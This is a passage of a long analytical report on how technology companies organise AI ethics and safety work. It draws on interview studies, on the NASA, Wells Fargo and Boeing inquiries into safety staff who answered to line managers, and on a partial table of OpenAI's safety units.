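An institutional logic is a field's shared assumptions about what counts as good reasons and good work. Metcalf and colleagues describe three in Silicon Valley and argue that each turns ethics into a task companies already know how to do.

Under meritocracy, companies assume that people who have solved hard technical problems are good at other hard problems too, so they trust their engineers to notice and judge possible harms. Engineers may know better than anyone whether a product can do what a critic fears, but they can also use that knowledge to dismiss the critic. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the engineers' judgement and leave its own procedures unchanged.

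Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, leads ethics owners to look for checklists, software that measures bias, and "best practices". These are useful, but a completed checklist can make the ethical question seem settled.

Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will recognise and reward the best products. Ethics owners who work under this assumption look for measures that don't reduce profits. A senior research leader explained that staff will ignore a review they regard as a pointless roadblock, because nobody makes them complete it. An executive worried that following rules that competitors ignore puts a company at a disadvantage.

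Ethics owners have good reasons to work within these assumptions. Engineers are more likely to help with a familiar kind of problem, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge, and a bias test that engineers run may do more good than a discussion they avoid. But the assumptions also make some questions hard to ask. A test can show that a product works worse for one group of users, but not whether the company should build the product at all.

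Following procedures can also make a company comfortable with danger. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures and had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. NASA at least knew clearly what it could not tolerate, such as the loss of a crew. Technology companies had no comparable limit, so they could more easily come to accept repeated ethical failures.

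Companies also copy one another with poor information. They can see a competitor's scandal and its public response, but they rarely hear about a product that the competitor decided not to launch. They may therefore copy its new committees and published principles without learning how its staff stopped something harmful. Outsiders seldom hear about these decisions either, though they are the best evidence that an ethics team has power.

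The researchers based these conclusions on their interpretation of their interviews and fieldwork. They did not compare companies that held the three assumptions strongly with companies that held them weakly, so the study can't show that checklists lead to worse products than other approaches.

Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, trace the difficulty to scale. Technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while "ethical harms remain tied to highly specific contexts". An online summary of the report lists scale as one of six tensions in the job, along with personal ethics, limiting harms, business models, impact that nobody can measure, and the interests of users and non-users. According to Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone’s job to think about ethics*, the report still argues that companies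 should employ people whose entire job is to consider the ethics of policies and products.

### Launch dates and targets

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at what happens when ethics staff ask for a change. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and gave some idea of how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe work inside a company.

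The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but product teams that said they wanted to help often didn't make the changes. Ali and colleagues attribute this to product launches, performance targets and frequent reorganisations.

Launches gave product managers control over time and money, which ethics staff needed most. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to satisfy investors, and product managers who had to meet those dates were reluctant to collect new data or retrain a model. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when major changes were expensive. Ethics staff had much better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, but they usually had no right to join that early.

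Targets caused a different problem, because companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and time spent on a website, and ethics staff had no equivalent. When they offered engineers software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer. A doctoral student whom the researchers call James interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The company didn't ask for similar proof that the feature was safe, so uncertainty favoured leaving it as it was.

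Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. They interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts a product team's plans, but fixing it might delay a launch or remove a feature. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, but product teams did not have to act on the results. A company that reports how many tests its teams ran may therefore be reporting the work that met the least resistance.

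Formal procedures did not remove the problem. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, managers asked an applied scientist to examine a major product three months before launch and said, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team, which made the final decision, refused to limit a feature it considered a selling point but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

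Many ethics staff approved of leaving decisions to product managers, who they believed were better placed to weigh harms against cost and usefulness. They saw their own job as giving those managers good information. This division of labour is defensible, but it leaves the company with nobody whose job is to refuse.

### How reorganisations break personal ties

Several people told Ali and colleagues that their companies kept rearranging teams. In theory, this suits Agile development, a way of building software through small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. James thought his company treated its structure like a website, making small changes to see what improved the figures. He had three bosses in a three-month internship. He lacked access to knowledge that would have helped him do the job better and avoid repeating projects others had already tried.

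Reorganisations are especially damaging for ethics staff because so much of their influence depends on personal contacts. One interviewee, Dave, used to find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Ayesha, had to judge how often she could message engineers before they lost patience. At the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, staff relied on such contacts to learn which products were coming and which they could examine. When a contact moves to another team, the new manager may not know the ethics worker, owes her no favours and has no duty to tell her about the next launch.

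How often a company reorganises greatly affects how many product teams an ethics researcher can reach through personal relationships. In an invented example, a researcher has good relations with the managers of 12 product teams. Each reorganisation replaces a third of her contacts, and she can win over two new managers every three months. If the company reorganises once a year, she drops to eight contacts and is back to 12 within six months. If it reorganises every three months, her contacts eventually vary between four, just after a reorganisation, and six, just before the next. A rule requiring her approval for every launch would cover all 12 teams however often the company reorganised.

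None of these studies counted contacts before and after a reorganisation. Ali and colleagues suggest that reorganisations could break ties, inferring this from what interviewees said about reorganisations and their reliance on relationships. The inference is plausible, but the interviews can't show how large the effect is.

James's account fits the innocent explanation for repeated changes to safety units, which is that the company reorganises everyone. But a company-wide reorganisation can still affect ethics workers more than others. A product manager with a new boss still has a product, a budget and a launch date, while an ethics worker whose contacts have moved may have lost most of her influence. An outsider who followed only the ethics team would see no change, because its name, staff and reporting line would be the same.

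Some reorganisations help. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics teams inside an engineering or product department could see more of what other teams were planning and choose their work to fit. Moving a team closer to the products can therefore replace personal favours with regular access. Written procedures and shared software should also survive staff changes better than friendships do. At the companies with the most developed practices, product teams had to pass an ethics review before release, alongside reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. That requirement would still apply after a new product manager took over.

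### The risk to the person who objects

When a company has no procedure for objecting, an employee who wants to stop a launch has to do it in her own name. Sam, a former employee of a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was risky because it was "not built into the process". Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch one day and have to become a whistle-blower without protection. He thought companies were putting this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions.

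Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups were more likely to feel obliged to speak up, partly because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and more likely to suffer for it. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. A single well-known case can discourage people at other companies from speaking up, whatever the details of the dispute.

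Ordinary career incentives also discourage objections. Companies promote people for launching products and meeting targets, so an engineer who spends a month on an ethical problem may have less to show at her annual review. If the people most willing to object burn out or leave, a company may hear fewer objections over time even if its products have not improved.

### What people do without a clear duty

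*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the earliest detailed picture of staff whose duties were unclear. In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

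The ethics owners improvised ways to persuade colleagues. One collected screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out about a problem. Several said colleagues listened to them because of their seniority, which suggests that a junior employee with the same concern might have been ignored.

By 2023, more of the ethics staff had official jobs. Of the 26 people that Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, 21 were full-time employees. They still had little authority of their own, so they relied on the law, the product's reputation for quality or a crisis. The law worked best. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A public scandal also gave ethics teams unusual freedom to change products, but only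 while the scandal lasted.

Ethics teams tended not to get work done when they could not borrow authority in one of these ways. A product manager on an ethics team said there was "virtually no way" to make a fairness improvement that clearly hurt the product if no legal risk was involved. Arguments about quality also favoured problems that affected many users over serious problems that affected few. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a software company can release.

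In the same study, a company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee, and someone else was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer. The company could truthfully have said that the work continued, although nobody was now paid to do it. Several other interviewees also lost their jobs, some before their interviews and some after. One said that the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

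### The managers who would inherit the work

If a company dissolves an ethics team, product managers are among the people most likely to take over its tasks. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked how these managers see their responsibilities. They interviewed 25 product managers, mostly at American technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. About half of those surveyed were product managers. All of them used generative AI at work or put it into products.

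Engineers and ethics staff had told earlier researchers that product managers decided whether to deal with an ethical problem. The product managers disagreed and thought their job was to uphold standards set by senior leaders. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked for problems, and one said he was trusting that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant in practice.

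Each group therefore believed that someone else made the decision. The groups may also have little contact with each other. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. This was an informal check of personal contacts, but it fits an interview in which a director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He explained that each team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product. When asked, he also said that he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch and that such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

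The table shows how many survey respondents had used each practice. Smith and colleagues distinguish practices that one person can carry out from those that need money, training or a team.

| Practice | Share of respondents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 47% | One person |
| Training in responsible AI | 43% | Company support |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% | One person |
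| Documenting data and models | 31% | One person |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30% | Company support |
| Testing for bias | 30% | Company support |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25% | Company support |
| Attacking the system to find weaknesses | 14% | Company support |
| None of these | 20% | |

The last two practices in the table are closest to what a safety unit does before a release, and they were the least common. Respondents were more likely to report each practice if their company had a policy on generative AI, stated principles or committed leaders. The strongest link was between having a policy and attacking the system to find weaknesses, with an odds ratio of 14.4. The difference in likelihood is smaller than that ratio. If 5% of respondents at companies without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply that about 43% of those at companies with one did,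 or less than nine times as many.

These are only associations, since a company that cares about safety may both write a policy and pay for testing. Many respondents worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail, and may only have used a chatbot at work, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often AI developers test their models. Google paid for the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, although the researchers promised that the company would not see the data.

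The results can support either side of the dispute over absorption. Product managers who assume that another team is handling ethics may pay more attention once that team has gone. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin proposed this effect for banks, where other managers seemed to relax after a risk officer arrived. But product managers will notice the change only if someone tells them the work is now theirs, and they can't audit a model without time and trained staff. A company that dissolves an ethics team and keeps rewarding managers only for launches gives them little reason to take over the team's work.

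Product teams may also resist taking on the work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed three data scientists and two people who promoted the procedures. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that getting people to engage with them was the more pressing problem. The study covers only one organisation, but it benefits from direct observation of people at work.

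People who did this work often wanted both shared responsibility and a veto. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped that responsible AI would become part of every product team's work, and most also imagined compulsory reviews before release. The researchers then held a workshop with 13 small groups from industry, universities, government and civil society. Several groups said that a company should first ask whether to build a system at all, and must stop work if the answer is no. They wanted a veto that commercial considerations could not override. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising, but it shows that they did not see shared responsibility as a substitute for one.

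### More formal, but still short of staff

Much of this evidence is several years old, and companies have since changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Early studies described individuals who tested for bias on their own initiative, often after a public complaint. Since 2023, studies have more often found specialist jobs, regular testing and required documentation. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets, which addresses one of the barriers Ali and colleagues described.

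Priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2019 and some from 2025, report that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics teams remain understaffed, and their deadlines often depend on the product team's schedule. A company can therefore have better job titles and procedures than in 2019 but still give its ethics staff too little time to examine a product properly.

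Legal pressure helps, but it doesn't guarantee good work. Practitioners in four surveys ranked privacy as their most important concern, which Deng and colleagues connect to privacy law. But a few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. This is policy–practice decoupling in fields where the law already forbids discrimination. It suggests that a legal duty protects a safety task better if the law also specifies who must do the work and what they need to know.

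Comparisons over time need some caution because later studies usually interviewed different people at different companies. One exception in the review is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them useful knowledge of the field but also ties them to one of the companies in it.

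### Who is missing from the interviews

The people in these studies volunteered. Only about one in six of those Ali and colleagues contacted took part, and many of the rest cited confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. It is unclear which way this biases the findings, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those in the worst disputes may have signed agreements that prevented them from talking.

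Almost no senior executives were interviewed. An ethics worker can report that a manager ignored her advice, but she may not know what other advice the manager received or whether the manager had good reasons to proceed. Deng and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, which found that their organisations struggled to put published ethics guidelines into practice. That supports the staff's general account but does not settle any particular dispute.

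The interviews mostly concern fairness, transparency and harmful content. Some participants came from trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and dangerous material on online platforms, but none of the five interview studies focuses on teams that test the most advanced models for catastrophic risks. Those teams may have more authority, because several AI developers have published procedures that require such tests before release. They may also find it harder than fairness teams to prove their worth, because nobody can count the disasters they prevented.

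## Official inquiries into safety and compliance functions controlled by the line

Researchers who rely on interviews rarely reach the executives who overrule an ethics team, but official investigators can often question those executives and read their e-mails. Inquiries at NASA, Wells Fargo and Boeing therefore show unusually precisely where warnings stopped. At all three organisations, safety or risk staff depended on the managers they were supposed to check. Meanwhile, American law was slowly beginning to address whom such staff report to.

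### Compliance officers and the law

In November 1991, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use to set punishments, introduced guidelines for companies. A convicted company could get a smaller fine if it had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. The judge calculates a base fine and multiplies it by a factor that depends on a culpability score. A company starts with five points, which gives a factor between 1 and 2. An effective programme removes three points, lowering the factor to between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, the range would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

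The 1991 guidelines called for companies to put senior people in charge of compliance but included little about reporting lines, and many companies gave the job to their legal department. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because a general counsel defends the company and may advise it to say as little as possible about a problem that a compliance officer should disclose. Defenders replied that compliance mostly requires knowing the law, and that employees speak more freely when legal privilege protects the conversation.

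In 1998, the health department's inspector general warned hospitals about placing compliance officers under the general counsel or the finance chief. When Pfizer settled allegations of illegal drug marketing in 2009, its agreement with the inspector general forbade both arrangements.

After Enron and other accounting scandals, the Sentencing Commission likewise revised its guidelines in 2004 to require that whoever ran a company's compliance programme day to day have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. Until 2010, a company generally lost its reduction if a senior executive had taken part in the crime. That year, the Commission began letting companies keep the reduction if the head of compliance reported directly to the board, the programme had discovered the crime before outsiders did, the company had promptly told the authorities,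 and no one running the programme was involved.

These rules strengthen access to the board more than the other three parts of independence. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades had received the reduction in fines. Companies with good programmes may avoid conviction, so the guidelines probably matter more as a model for prosecutors and settlements than as a way to reduce fines.

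### NASA before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners had realised that no witness had ever mentioned NASA's safety staff.

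NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was responsible for the boosters. Its head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety staff reported to the managers who prepared shuttles for launch. NASA's chief engineer in Washington had overall responsibility for safety but only 20 staff. One spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

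The evidence of danger had been growing for two years. The first nine flights had produced only one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed, but more than half of the flights from the tenth onward had one. Marshall's quality chief said afterwards that the pattern would have been obvious to anyone who put the figures together, but nobody had. In 1985, after severe O-ring damage in a different joint, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which marked the problem as serious enough to justify not launching. Marshall did not report the constraint to the managers above it, although NASA's rules required it to.

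The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers reversed the advice. Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

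NASA once had a crew safety panel with members from engineering, project management and the astronaut office, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its first chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its functions. The commission thought the old panel might have identified the kinds of problems that destroyed Challenger. That is speculation, but the merger is a documented case of oversight work disappearing along with the unit that did it.

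NASA had also reduced its safety staff after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, apparently because it thought routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights rose.

### Why the first reform did not last

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give its head that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and depended on funding from the programmes it checked.

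The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists the reviews that followed. Most of them found the same weakness.

| Year | Reviewer | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress | Safety offices at the centres got most of their money from the activities they checked | NASA did not centralise the funding |
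| 1996 | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Streamlining the shuttle programme had not created unacceptable risks | NASA continued to streamline it |
| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | The safety organisation was not independent enough | NASA formed another team to plan improvements |
| 2002 | Task force on contracting out shuttle work | No truly independent safety function could halt a critical part of a mission | The shuttle programme still controlled safety when Columbia flew |

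The safety staff never received all the independence the commission had recommended, so "erosion" only partly describes what happened. The independence they did have was vulnerable mainly because of how NASA funded it. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the centres, so when their budget shrank, they could afford less checking of their own work. Oversight could therefore weaken even if nobody decided to weaken it. The end of the Cold War had removed the political case for large increases in NASA's budget, and the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade.

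In 1996, NASA also handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor. Its staff moved from "oversight", a comprehensive system of inspections, to "insight", which relied on reviews and measurements of the contractor's performance. NASA cut compulsory inspections by more than half. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and the safety staff lost much of the expertise they needed to challenge an engineering analysis, which a better reporting line would not have restored.

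A long run of safe flights made all this easier to accept. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. The damage from the 1996 contract also appeared slowly, which is why one group of reviewers could approve the changes and another could condemn their effects three years later. This fits the prediction that oversight loses authority when outside pressure falls. The headquarters safety office remained on the organisation chart, as decoupling theory would predict.

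By 2003, one manager at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles and so answered to the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters that covered his own work for the programme. Because one person held all four roles, they were not independent checks.

### Columbia

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles so often over 22 years that managers regarded it as a maintenance problem.

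A team of engineers wanted images of the damage to Columbia while it was in orbit, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Engineers at two NASA centres wrote worried e-mails to each other, but these never reached the mission managers. The team's 40-minute briefing on the possible damage shrank to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting.

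Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the crucial discussion before the Challenger launch in 1986. Safety staff did attend the meetings about Columbia in 2003 but were largely silent, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed on their lack of "capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program". It is easy to announce that safety staff will attend meetings, but they also need the means to produce their own analysis and the standing to insist on it.

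The board recommended that an independent technical authority take over the shuttle's engineering requirements. Only this authority could waive a requirement, and it would independently verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

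Targeting waivers made sense because NASA had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards it tracked that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

NASA's administrator promised to comply fully with the recommendations (PBS, 2003). The agency later gave technical authority over engineering and safety to people who are not funded by the programmes they check and who can appeal disputes as far as the administrator. The separate funding addressed the dependence on programme money that the General Accounting Office had identified in 1990.

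### Wells Fargo

Between January 2011 and March 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. Employees under pressure to meet targets had sold customers products they did not need, and some had opened accounts without permission. For Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), lawyers for the bank's independent directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

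The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Carrie Tolstedt headed the division, and its risk officer and head of human resources both reported to her. The risk officer had only a dotted line to the central risk department. Michael Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, could take a concern to the chief executive or the board but could not order the division to change anything.

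Loughlin heard about the problem as early as 2012, when Lisa Stevens, a senior regional manager, told him that the division's sales goals were unrealistic. He asked the division to explain its goals to a committee of senior managers that dealt with risk, and was very dissatisfied with the presentation, which had a lot of jargon and few figures. At a later meeting of Stevens's managers, two of them told him about high sales pressure. In response, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin. He told Stevens that the instruction was ridiculous, but he had no authority over Tolstedt. When he asked the division's head of human resources to speak to the committee about staff turnover, Tolstedt objected, and Loughlin postponed the presentation. The presentation, finally given in June 2013, showed that 42% of branch and call-centre staff had left in a year.

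Reports to the board first listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" in February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about them. A year later, Loughlin thought the division had made significant progress, and the risk reports to the board lowered the rating from high to medium. The board's Risk Committee had asked for the total number of dismissals across the division, but a presentation to the committee in May 2015 mentioned only 230. The total for 2014 alone was 1,327. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals only in September 2016, through the bank's settlements with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

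Control by the division does not explain every failure. The company's operational risk chief, who worked outside the division, knew that it dismissed about 1,000 people a year over sales practices, but she considered the number low for a business of that size. Internal auditors also had access to information about the problem, but they reviewed individual controls and largely found them effective. Shared Assessments points out that they rated the division's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014. The auditors did their reviews but missed the problem, which is closer to means–ends decoupling than to interference from the line.

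In 2016, the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its business units to the central risk department and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. It also centralised much of human resources. The directors concluded that they should have centralised risk staff sooner. But the bank also abolished product sales goals in its branches, and one set of figures suggests that the goals mattered at least as much as the reporting lines. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited a meaningful amount of money fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Much of this recovery came after the growth in sales goals had slowed and before the risk staff moved. Managers and the press were also paying more attention to the problem in those years, so the figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

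The directors were investigating a failure they had played a part in. The California State Assembly noted that the chair of the board's Risk Committee was one of the four directors who oversaw the inquiry. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report had failed to find the root causes, prevent a repetition or restore trust. The directors admitted some mistakes of their own, including being too slow to press for Tolstedt's removal. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. The report is most reliable on what managers wrote to one another at the time and least reliable on how much the board could have known.

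The new reporting lines did not satisfy the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banking companies. In February 2018, it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. Wells Fargo had moved thousands of people to a new department in about two years, but it took more than seven years to convince the Federal Reserve that its controls worked well enough, and the cap lasted until June 2025. The cap also gave the business heads a commercial reason to want risk management fixed, because weak risk management now limited the growth of the whole bank.

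### Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it does not have enough staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selected, managed and paid these representatives.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a report on the crashes, which the committee published in September 2020. The report reflects one party's judgement, but it relies heavily on dated e-mails and Boeing's own records.

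Some of the representatives had known about serious problems for years. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

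In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, a representative asked inside Boeing whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if it received false sensor data, both of which occurred in each of the two crashes. Boeing did not properly address the questions, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

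The representatives did not always break a rule by staying silent. In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence of a problem with independence almost two years before the first crash. The survey does not prove that pressure silenced the people who knew about MCAS, since some of them may have assumed that colleagues were dealing with it.

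The FAA was also a weak safeguard, even though it is legally separate from Boeing. Its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA safety employees who replied did not believe the agency would address safety concerns.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve individual representatives and made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with their work. The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, more than five years after the first crash. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a representative through pay or through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

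In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations in 2023 and 2024. The agency said that in one case, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the representative had determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives taking alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the faults that Boeing's staff find with those its own inspectors find.

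### The missing successes

Governments and boards order inquiries after disasters. They rarely investigate a company whose safety staff reported to the line for twenty years without a serious accident, so such companies are almost absent from this evidence.

Suppose 200 companies do dangerous work. In 160 of them, safety staff report to the line, and in the other 40 they are independent. If 5% of each group has a disaster, the first group will have eight disasters and the second will have two. Someone who read all ten inquiry reports would find that safety staff reported to the line in 80% of the cases, and might conclude that this arrangement causes disasters, even though the risk was the same in both groups.

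NASA's record shows that a weak safety organisation does not usually lead to an immediate disaster. Two inquiries condemned the shuttle programme's safety arrangements, but it lost crews on only two of its 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. An executive who looked at any one year would probably have seen a system that worked.

Investigators also know the outcome, so an e-mail that predicted a disaster stands out to them. At the time, managers may have received many others about dangers that never materialized. When later books and articles agree with an inquiry, their agreement often adds little support because they draw on the same evidence. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that the Rogers Commission's interpretation has dominated writing about Challenger, and that journalists and academics have relied on the commission's material.

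Inquiries are therefore much better evidence of how a warning can get lost than of how often this happens. The Columbia board partly made up for the bias by looking at organisations with good safety records. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that carries out independent checks for the U.S. Air Force on whether rockets are ready to launch, without cost or schedule pressure. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that went through this process, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. However, the military and commercial launches may have differed in other ways, such as rocket type and funding. The board also chose its examples because they had succeeded, which introduces the opposite bias.

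### Safety work inside engineering

Another of the board's examples is one of the best arguments for embedding safety staff. Naval Reactors, which runs the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the engineers who set the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate group that watches them. At NASA, by contrast, system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. The board criticised NASA's safety staff both for depending on the shuttle programme and for being too far from the engineering.

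These criticisms are compatible because safety staff can work closely with engineers without answering to the manager responsible for the deadline. Naval Reactors keeps technical authority, and the funding for it, separate from the programme managers, who have to consider cost and schedule. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many changes in priorities elsewhere.

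The early warnings in all three cases came from people close to the work: the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, the Boeing representative who asked about repeated MCAS activation, and the regional managers who complained about sales goals. The warnings failed because these people had no reliable way to reach someone able and willing to act on them.

Wells Fargo's managers believed that keeping risk officers in the business units had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unscathed. The directors' report records this belief without testing it, but it is plausible. Bad loans eventually reduce a division's profits, so its head has a reason to listen to a risk officer who warns about them. The head of the division that opened unwanted accounts had a reason to ignore warnings, because the accounts made its sales figures look better for years. Embedded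 oversight is likely to work better when a risk hurts the line's own results soon enough for its managers to care.

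## OpenAI's safety units, 2023 to 2026

The public record of how OpenAI rearranges its safety work is unusually full, because the company publishes its procedures and many former safety staff have explained why they left. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI closed three units concerned with safety or the company's mission, put a fourth under a new executive and divided the work of a fifth by subject. Investigators published internal e-mails about the failures at Boeing and Wells Fargo, but none have done so for these changes, so outsiders know much less about who overruled whom at OpenAI than about who left.

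### Five units and where their work went

In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do.

| Unit | Dates | Task | Reporting line | OpenAI's explanation of the change | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Led by the chief scientist and Jan Leike | Closer integration with other research | Other research teams |
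| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Advice on preparing the company and society for AGI | Not known | Not known | Other teams, including Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Not known | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
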